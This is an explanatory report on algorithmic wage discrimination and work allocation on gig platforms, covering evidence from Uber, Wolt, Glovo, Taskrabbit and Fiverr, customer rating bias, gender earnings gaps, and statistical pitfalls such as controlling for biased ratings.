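Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that platforms pay people differently for the same work. She drew on several years of ethnographic research among drivers in California. Ethnographers spend long periods with a group as well as interviewing its members, so they can see how people's views and habits change as a company changes its rules.

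Dubal defines "algorithmic wage discrimination" as using detailed data about workers to personalise their pay. It resembles price discrimination, in which a shop charges customers different prices for the same thing. The term applies even without proof that women or Black drivers earn less.

Personalised pay could also affect who gets the work. Suppose two drivers are equally close to a passenger. One usually accepts trips that pay $6, while the other refuses anything below $8. A company that predicts this can save $2 by sending the trip to the first driver. The second driver would lose offers because of past refusals and would probably experience this as a punishment, even though the software selected drivers only by price.

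If the software penalises refusals, a driver who refuses low-paying trips should also get fewer higher-paying ones. If it only directs $6 offers to drivers who will accept them, that driver should stop getting the $6 offers but still be offered trips that pay $8 or more.

Some drivers have run small tests for personalised pay. The radio station WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. Sitting together ruled out location as the cause, but one session is not enough to tell a personal profile from random variation, such as a pricing experiment. If the same brother had received the better offer in 16 of 20 sessions, a result that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

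In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (May 2026), Arjun, a courier in Edinburgh, says that when he turns down a £3 order, the rider next to him may get it for £3.50 or £4. The platform might value the other rider more highly. It might instead raise the price after each refusal until somebody accepts, in which case Arjun would have been offered the higher price if he had been second.

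### Wolt, where couriers found the system lenient

Workers on some platforms report milder management. For *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), one of the researchers spent six months as a courier for Wolt, a Finnish delivery company, and the pair also interviewed other couriers. The couriers liked that Wolt imposed no penalties or pay cuts, and they could contact human support staff to cancel orders that involved delays. Kusk and Bossen call this "lenient algorithmic management" and contrast it with the management described in research on Uber and Instacart.

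Wolt couriers still had to work at peak hours and combine several deliveries to use their time well, so a parent who was never free at dinner time would have earned less even without a score.

Wolt's first transparency report, in August 2022, said that the company assigned orders to couriers only by location and vehicle type and did not use "any kind of ranking or rating". In *Wolt*, Kayser-Bril (2022) asked couriers in Denmark, Germany and Slovakia about this for the research group AlgorithmWatch. A Berlin rider who was happy with the company suggested that colleagues who complained of low earnings might be lazy and slow, and that the algorithm therefore gave them fewer orders. Another rider was convinced that late deliveries and customer ratings affected his offers.

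Wolt's statement contradicted what the riders suspected, and AlgorithmWatch couldn't verify it. Wolt's version seems more likely, because the statement was specific and the riders were guessing from the orders they happened to get. But the riders had some reason for their suspicion, because Wolt asked customers to rate the delivery experience as a whole, and riders couldn't see those ratings or check what Wolt did with them.

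Workers can also be unaware of a score that does exist, such as Glovo's second rating for couriers in Italy. Interviews are good evidence of what workers experience and fear, and of how they respond. They also suggest causes worth testing. For example, drivers who helped with the Oxford audit, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, suspected that the workforce had grown. Researchers need the software's code, its records or an experiment to find out what rule it follows.

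Working conditions can also vary within one company. Szabó's (2025) thesis, based on fieldwork in Budapest from January to April 2025, found that Wolt was using intermediary companies to manage migrant couriers, who were under tighter control. These couriers could face a strict manager even if the dispatch software had not become stricter.

The findings also depend on which couriers a researcher meets. FAOS's *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025), from a Danish employment research centre, summarises a study of six years of Wolt data. The study found that most couriers worked only sporadically or part-time for a limited period, while a smaller group worked roughly full-time for up to two years. If 80 couriers each work 50 hours before leaving and another 20 each work 1,500, the 20 account for 88% of the hours, so a researcher who approaches couriers outside restaurants will mostly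 meet those 20. They know the app best and have the most to lose from a bad score. Couriers who left because they received too few offers would be the hardest to find, although they might have the most useful evidence.

### How a suspected score changes conduct

A worker who believes that refusals count against them has a reason to accept bad jobs, even if the belief is false. Susan, a driver in Nairobi, told Human Rights Watch that she accepts trips to places where she feels unsafe because refusing or cancelling lowers her rating. Platforms have suspended her several times, and she said suspensions start at 24 hours and get longer. A driver who had only heard about such penalties from a colleague might accept the same trips.

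Even when a platform publishes its scores, workers may have to meet strict targets for uncertain rewards. Elie, a full-time Uber driver in Beirut, has to keep his customer rating above 4.9 and his cancellation rate at or below 4% to stay in the top tier. He said his earnings still vary sharply from week to week, even when he drives the same hours.

Workers who think the app rewards long hours, as some Indian workers did, may stay logged in for longer. But low pay also makes people work longer, so it is difficult to tell how much of the extra time comes from suspected scoring. IBGE found that Brazilian platform workers averaged 44.8 hours a week, 5.5 more than other private-sector workers, but earned 8.3% less per hour.

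The same problem arises with people who work when they are ill or exhausted. Alejandro G., a diabetic driver in Houston without health insurance, told Human Rights Watch for its 2025 report that he sometimes got home at 4 or 5 am because he was trying to earn another $50 or $60. He blamed money rather than a rating. A score that counts absences, as Deliveroo's did in Italy, gives workers another reason not to stay at home, even if they only suspect that absences count.

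Fear can also stop workers from protesting or complaining. Workers in several countries told Human Rights Watch that joining a protest might affect their access to work, and riders in Bologna had similar worries about striking. One of Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said that some Indian platforms had deactivated people who protested or complained. A few such deactivations, or even rumours of them, could discourage many other workers.

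A survey led by the University of Cambridge suggests that about two thirds of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers in Britain may work in fear of unfair feedback, according to Lewis Silkin's *Riders and drivers in the UK gig economy suffer anxiety over ratings* (2025). This anxiety harms workers even if their feedback never affects which jobs they are offered.

Some workers try to outwit the software. Sandor, a Wolt courier interviewed for Haldrup's Danish dissertation, considered most of the loopholes harmless. These tactics may eventually help the company. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) used 37 interviews with platform managers to examine whether workers who resist these systems inadvertently strengthen them. For example, if couriers found that switching the app off and on again brought better orders, the company could notice and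 remove the advantage for everyone.

A platform can benefit from a rumoured penalty without building one, because couriers who believe in it refuse fewer orders. The belief is also hard to disprove. Couriers who accept every order never find out what would happen if they refused one, and if offers stop coming anyway, they can blame a late delivery or a bad review. Wolt's experience suggests that a denial from the company may not help much.

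Couriers could get better evidence by working together. In Scotland, a group supported by the University of Edinburgh already records its members' orders, pay and patterns in how platforms distribute work. Such a group could toss a coin each morning to decide who refuses their first three offers and who accepts them, then compare their waits for orders that evening and the next day. Because the coin would decide who refuses, a lasting difference could not be due to more selective couriers working in quieter areas. The couriers would lose some pay and, if the rumours were true, some of the next day's orders.

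## What outcome data show about sex, race and other protected traits

Couriers could use a coin toss to test whether they lose work by refusing orders, but the test would not show whether women, migrants or disabled people lose more work than others for refusing. To find that out, researchers need outcome data, meaning figures on the scores, work or pay of different groups.

Care duties, illness and worship limit when and how much people can work, so a score that counts deliveries or weekend shifts can disadvantage people with certain protected traits even if it records every shift correctly. The Palermo court found this for religion, age and disability.

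A trait can also affect a score through other people's judgements. If a customer gives a Black plumber four stars for work that would have earned a white plumber five, the record itself is wrong. A company can excuse a missed week after seeing a medical certificate, but it can't tell which four-star ratings should have been fives, so biased ratings are harder to correct.

### When a platform replaced stars with thumbs

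Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles tested for customer bias in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. They obtained records from an online home-services platform in the United States and Canada and agreed not to name it. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the data covered 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings.

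Customers at first rated workers from one to five stars. The platform then switched to a thumbs up or thumbs down. Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour* explains that the new form asked only whether the customer would use the worker again. Because the platform gave no warning of the change, the researchers could compare ratings before and after it without worrying that people had already adjusted.

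| | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, five-star scale | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Ratings with the full five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Income under the five-star scale | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Thumbs up, two-point scale | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Income of workers who joined after the switch | No racial gap for the same job | No racial gap for the same job |

A difference of 0.07 stars could cost workers 9% of their income because the platform used their average ratings to set their share of the revenue from later jobs. In a hypothetical example, workers rated 4.75 or higher keep 55% of what the customer pays, and everyone else keeps 50%. On a $100 job, a worker rated 4.79 gets $55 and one rated 4.72 gets $50, about 9% less. The study is therefore evidence about pay, and doesn't show that non-white workers received fewer jobs.

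The gap's disappearance doesn't by itself prove that customers were biased, because a two-point scale would also have hidden a real difference between good and excellent work. The researchers' follow-up experiments are better evidence because they asked online participants to rate workers of different races whose performance was equivalent. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Their beliefs had less effect when they could choose only thumbs up or down. Telling people to consider only whether the work was good or bad also helped, even when they used stars.

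Together, the platform data and the experiments are strong evidence that bias lowered these workers' ratings and pay. However, the researchers studied only men and have called for other teams to repeat the work. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* adds that changing the scale might also reduce discrimination by gender, age or disability, but that this needs more research.

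The same ratings could do considerable harm if a platform used them to allocate work. The Florence version of Glovo's score stretches the rating scale and gives customer feedback a 33% weight. If star averages in a city ran from 4.5 to 5, this formula would turn a gap of 0.07 stars into a loss of about 0.23 points out of 5. A courier in Florence could lose only slightly more for having the worst no-show record in the city.

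### Ratings and search position on Taskrabbit and Fiverr

Earlier evidence suggests that a two-point scale doesn't always remove the gap. *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) used public profiles collected in late 2015 from 3,707 workers on Taskrabbit and 9,788 on Fiverr, where freelancers sell online services such as logo design. Neither site published workers' race or gender, so the researchers paid people to judge both from profile photos. These labels may be wrong, but they resemble what a customer would assume from the same photo.

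Taskrabbit customers rated workers with a thumbs up or down. Black workers had slightly lower ratings, averaging 0.97 out of 1 compared with 0.98 for white workers. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers accounted for experience and recent activity. Even a gap this small could matter, because Taskrabbit gave "Elite" status to very active workers with at least 98% positive reviews, and only the white workers' average met that threshold. Most workers in both groups had perfect ratings, however, so the difference came from a minority of workers.

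The researchers also recorded the order in which Taskrabbit listed workers in its ten largest cities. Listing order is closer to allocation, because clients hire from the list and notice the names at the top more. Black workers tended to appear lower than white workers with similar records, and Asian workers tended to appear higher. When Hannák and colleagues separated the results by both race and gender, white women and Black men ranked lower than white men, while Black women ranked higher. Which groups were disadvantaged also varied by city.

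This uneven pattern makes deliberate discrimination unlikely. The researchers suggest that the software may have used customers' ratings, reviews or clicks, and so reflected the preferences of customers in each city. They had no data on who was hired, so they couldn't measure how much work people lost by being ranked lower. Taskrabbit may have changed its ranking since 2015.

Researchers found no significant link between race or gender and search position on Fiverr. But Black workers had lower ratings and 38% fewer reviews than white workers with similar profiles. Clients may have hired Black workers less often, or hired them as often but written fewer reviews.

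Customers on these sites choose their workers, so different groups may serve different kinds of customer. A study of 25 American restaurants largely avoids this problem, because the restaurants assigned diners to servers in rotation. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes the results, based on 259,281 customer surveys from 2016. Ratings were 0.8% lower for women than for men, and 0.6% lower for minority servers than for white servers, after the researchers accounted for factors such as experience, speed and how busy the restaurant was.

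A typical server averaged 8.75 out of 10, so 0.8% is about 0.07 points. Ratings were so close together that losing 0.1 points moved a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Managers used the ratings to evaluate servers, and low ratings in the industry can lead to fewer hours or worse shifts. The reported results don't include how many shifts anyone lost this way.

### The 7% gap among Uber drivers

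Customer bias isn't necessary for a pay gap to arise. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million American Uber drivers, whose pay came from a formula that took no account of sex. Women still earned about 7% less per hour than men. The researchers attribute the whole gap to three factors:

- Experience. Drivers earn more as they learn how to use the app and where to find good trips, and the men had more experience on average.
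- Place. Men and women drove in different areas, partly because of where they lived and how safe they felt.
- Speed. Men drove slightly faster, so they could complete more trips in an hour.

A small difference in speed can affect earnings even when drivers spend much of their time waiting. If one driver takes 20 minutes per trip and another takes 19, and both wait ten minutes between trips, the faster driver completes about 3% more trips an hour.

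Among the researchers, Cody Cook and Jonathan Hall had worked at Uber, and John List had been its chief economist. These links probably explain how the team got data that outside researchers lack, but they also gave some of its members a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the company. Independent researchers would need similar access to replicate the result.

Evidence from other countries suggests a gap of this size is plausible. Adhvaryu, Adiputri and colleagues (2026), in *Women in the Platform Economy*, worked with major motorbike and scooter platforms and surveyed 2,557 drivers in India and 3,006 in Indonesia. Women earned 6–8% less per hour in India and 8–22% less in Indonesia. The researchers link the gaps to differences in when and where men and women worked and what kind of work they did, and think safety and domestic duties probably shaped those choices. Women were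 only 0.8% of drivers in India and 1.5% in Indonesia, so these figures describe the few women who overcame the barriers to joining.

None of these gaps measures allocation directly, because hourly pay depends on fares and speed as well as offers. The Uber study makes it less likely that a hidden score greatly reduced the work women received independently of the three factors. But a score could have worked through one of them. If the software gave better trips to drivers with longer records, for example, the benefit would have appeared in the study as a return to experience.

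Uber has also changed its system since the first version of the study appeared in 2018. Its reward tiers now give drivers priority based partly on points for completed trips. If women still drive fewer hours on average, the tiers could widen the gap, but a study of the older system can't show whether they have.

### Discrimination, neutral reward or both

People who see the 7% gap as a neutral reward can point out that Uber paid men and women by the same formula. Passengers benefit when drivers know the city and complete trips quickly. On this view, it would be unfair to pay a man less per trip than an equally productive woman just to equalise the averages.

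Critics reply that many of the choices behind the gap aren't freely made. *Gender and Digital Platform Work During Turbulent Times* (2026) attributes the difference in location to constraints, including safety and the need to work close to family. The Uber study's wording also changed, from drivers' "preferences" about where to work in the summary of the 2018 version to "preferences and constraints" in the published version.

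A woman who avoids a nightlife district because she dislikes the traffic is in a different position from one who avoids it because passengers have harassed her there, but both would look the same in Uber's location data. The study can therefore explain where the gap came from, but not whether it was fair.

Both sides can be partly right under the EU test for indirect discrimination, because whether a rule causes a disadvantage and whether the company can justify it are separate questions. A 7% gap is good evidence of disadvantage. Paying drivers for completed trips is easy to justify in general, though a bonus that encouraged speeding would not be. When the disadvantage comes from differences in experience, it is harder to identify a rule to challenge, because drivers who learn the city would earn more under almost any method of pay.

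A behavioural score can reduce a worker's earnings by more than the pay for the trips she didn't do. Suppose a woman completes 20% fewer trips than a man because she looks after a parent. She earns 20% less because she did less work. If the company then puts her in a lower tier and she also gets fewer offers per hour, it has to justify that additional loss, and fair pay for each trip doesn't justify it.

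Pay at Chinese delivery companies shows this kind of amplification. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Women workers in China's gig economy face discrimination, lower pay, unsafe conditions*, couriers who complete more orders are paid more for each one. Women usually complete fewer, and a 2022 study found that about 44% of women earned less than 5 yuan per order, compared with a quarter of men. If one courier completes 300 orders at 5 yuan each and another completes 600 at 6 yuan, the second earns 2.4 times as much for twice as many orders.

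The Palermo ruling represents the stricter legal view that a company may not ignore workers' circumstances. The summary published with De Petris lists gender among the affected traits, but the judge's conclusion does not. The stricter view fits Glovo's booking score better than Uber's old pay formula, because Glovo ranked couriers against each other and one courier's higher score could take a slot from another, whereas an Uber driver's higher speed didn't lower other drivers' fares.

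People also disagree about who is responsible for customers' bias. Brookings notes that American discrimination law focuses on employers and largely does not regulate customers. It proposes that regulators treat customer scores as an employment test whenever an employer uses them for scheduling, discipline or promotion. The employer would then have to show that the scores were relevant to the job and that no less discriminatory measure would work. That seems reasonable, since only the company decides whether a customer's biased rating leads to fewer shifts. Self-employed couriers might not benefit, however, because the proposal relies on a law that protects employees.

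### Few studies measure who gets the work

Most of this evidence concerns ratings or pay. Few studies measure allocation by sex or race, and there is even less evidence on migration status, age and disability. Recent studies tend to include either detailed allocation data or information about protected traits, but seldom both.

*More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025), a preliminary paper, shows that a large delivery platform used past performance to direct more orders to drivers it considered high-quality. Customers were more satisfied as a result. The paper doesn't establish whether any protected group received fewer orders, which would depend partly on whether the platform's measure of quality was biased.

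The closest result on sex comes from a 2022 study of Chunyu Doctor, a Chinese online health service, cited in *Gender Pay Gap in the Gig Economy*. Female doctors received 12.5% fewer consultation requests than male doctors, even though they charged 2.5% less. The study linked the difference to the platform's ranking algorithm, but patients could also have preferred male doctors, in which case women would have received fewer requests even with a random ranking. To separate the two causes, the platform could shuffle the list for some patients and measure how much of the gap remained.

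*Navigating algorithmic control*, a study of women's experiences of ride-hailing and delivery work in five Chinese cities, argues that dispatch and ranking can favour traditionally masculine traits. For example, a system that rewards long hours and late-night availability would tend to do this. The study helps identify which rules to test, but it doesn't measure how many orders those rules move from women to men.

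Passengers' cancellations could also lead to unequal allocation. IDinsight's *Who are gig workers?* reports that customers in Indonesia cancel on women drivers more often than on men. A dispatch system that weights matches by their predicted chance of completion, as DiDi's does, could offer fewer trips to drivers whose passengers often cancel, even if those drivers never cancel themselves. Nobody has shown that this happens to women in Indonesia, but platforms could check by counting passengers' and drivers' cancellations separately.

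A lawsuit in Turin may produce better evidence. In *Invisible Barriers*, Druetta describes two women's claim that Glovo's scoring put female couriers at a structural disadvantage because of care duties and physical performance. Druetta works for a law firm preparing research to support the case, which was due for a first hearing in October 2025. Glovo's records could show the scores and hours of every courier in the city, which would be far more informative than the two women's experience.

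### Missing traits and missing workers

Platforms often don't know a worker's race, religion or disability, and public records contain even less. Chicago publishes data on hundreds of millions of ride-hailing trips, but removes all information about the drivers to protect their privacy. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to work around this in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* by building hypothetical drivers from the trip data. Their program joined trips into a working day when each trip began within 15 minutes and a mile of the end of the previous one.

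The method showed large differences between areas. In 2023, one group of hypothetical drivers on the South Side made as little as $12.74 an hour, even before Uber or Lyft took its share. But the method can't show whether those drivers were mostly Black, women or migrants, or whether one person really made all the trips in a working day.

Researchers sometimes guess workers' traits from names or photos, and wrong guesses usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose one group gets ten orders an evening and an equally large group gets eight. If researchers put a quarter of each group in the wrong category, the averages will be 9.5 and 8.5, and they will find only half the true gap. This could have happened in the restaurant study, where one tool for guessing ethnicity from names was only about 75% accurate. The researchers also used a second tool and checked disagreements by hand.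 Asking workers to report their own traits would be more accurate, though people who fear discrimination may be less willing to answer.

Workers who have left are also missing from many datasets. Suppose all the men on a platform get ten orders an evening, while 60 women get ten and 40 women get four. The women average 7.6. If those 40 women give up, the remaining women average ten, and a survey the next month will show no gap. Hannák and colleagues could see only active accounts, and suggested collecting the profiles repeatedly to find out who disappeared. A platform could do this much more easily, because it already has each worker's last login date.

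### How controlling for a score can hide its bias

Even with complete data, researchers can make a biased rating look harmless by controlling for it, because comparing only workers with the same rating removes the effect they are looking for. Controlling for predicted acceptance in a test of dispatch causes the same problem.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 couriers do equally good work, but customers underrate group B. The software gives ten orders an evening to couriers with a high rating and six to those with a low one.

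| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers with a high rating | 80 | 50 |
| Couriers with a low rating | 20 | 50 |
| Orders for each highly rated courier | 10 | 10 |
| Orders for each low-rated courier | 6 | 6 |
| Average orders per courier | 9.2 | 8.0 |

Group B gets 13% fewer orders, but the gap disappears when a researcher controls for ratings, because in both groups highly rated couriers get ten orders and low-rated couriers get six. The software therefore treats equally rated couriers alike, but bias still reduces group B's orders by affecting who gets a high rating.

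Equal treatment at the same rating can even hide a disadvantage for group B. If customers hold its members to a stricter standard, its highly rated couriers will tend to do better work than highly rated couriers in group A, yet get the same number of orders.

This problem affects the Taskrabbit results, because Hannák and colleagues controlled for ratings when they compared search positions, although they had already found that Black workers received lower ratings. Their estimate therefore leaves out any effect of those lower ratings on search position, and the total disadvantage may have been larger. The restaurant researchers also controlled for servers' past ratings, but as an extra test of whether a gap would remain. A gap that remains after this control is evidence of bias. If the gap had disappeared, that would not have ruled out bias, because past customers could have been biased in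 the same way.

Leaving ratings out risks mistaking differences in performance for discrimination, since some low ratings reflect poor work. It is better to report the gap both with and without the rating, and to control for performance using a measure customers can't influence, such as whether the courier arrived on time. In the example, the researcher would report a gap of 1.2 orders overall and none between couriers with equal ratings. If punctuality was also equal, biased ratings would be a likely explanation for the overall gap.

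Controlling for recorded behaviour works less well when a trait affects the score through a worker's circumstances. A log-in record can accurately show that a disabled courier missed more shifts, but controlling for those absences would remove much of the disability's estimated effect. Whether to control for them depends on whether the company may fairly hold the absences against the courier, which can't be determined from the data.
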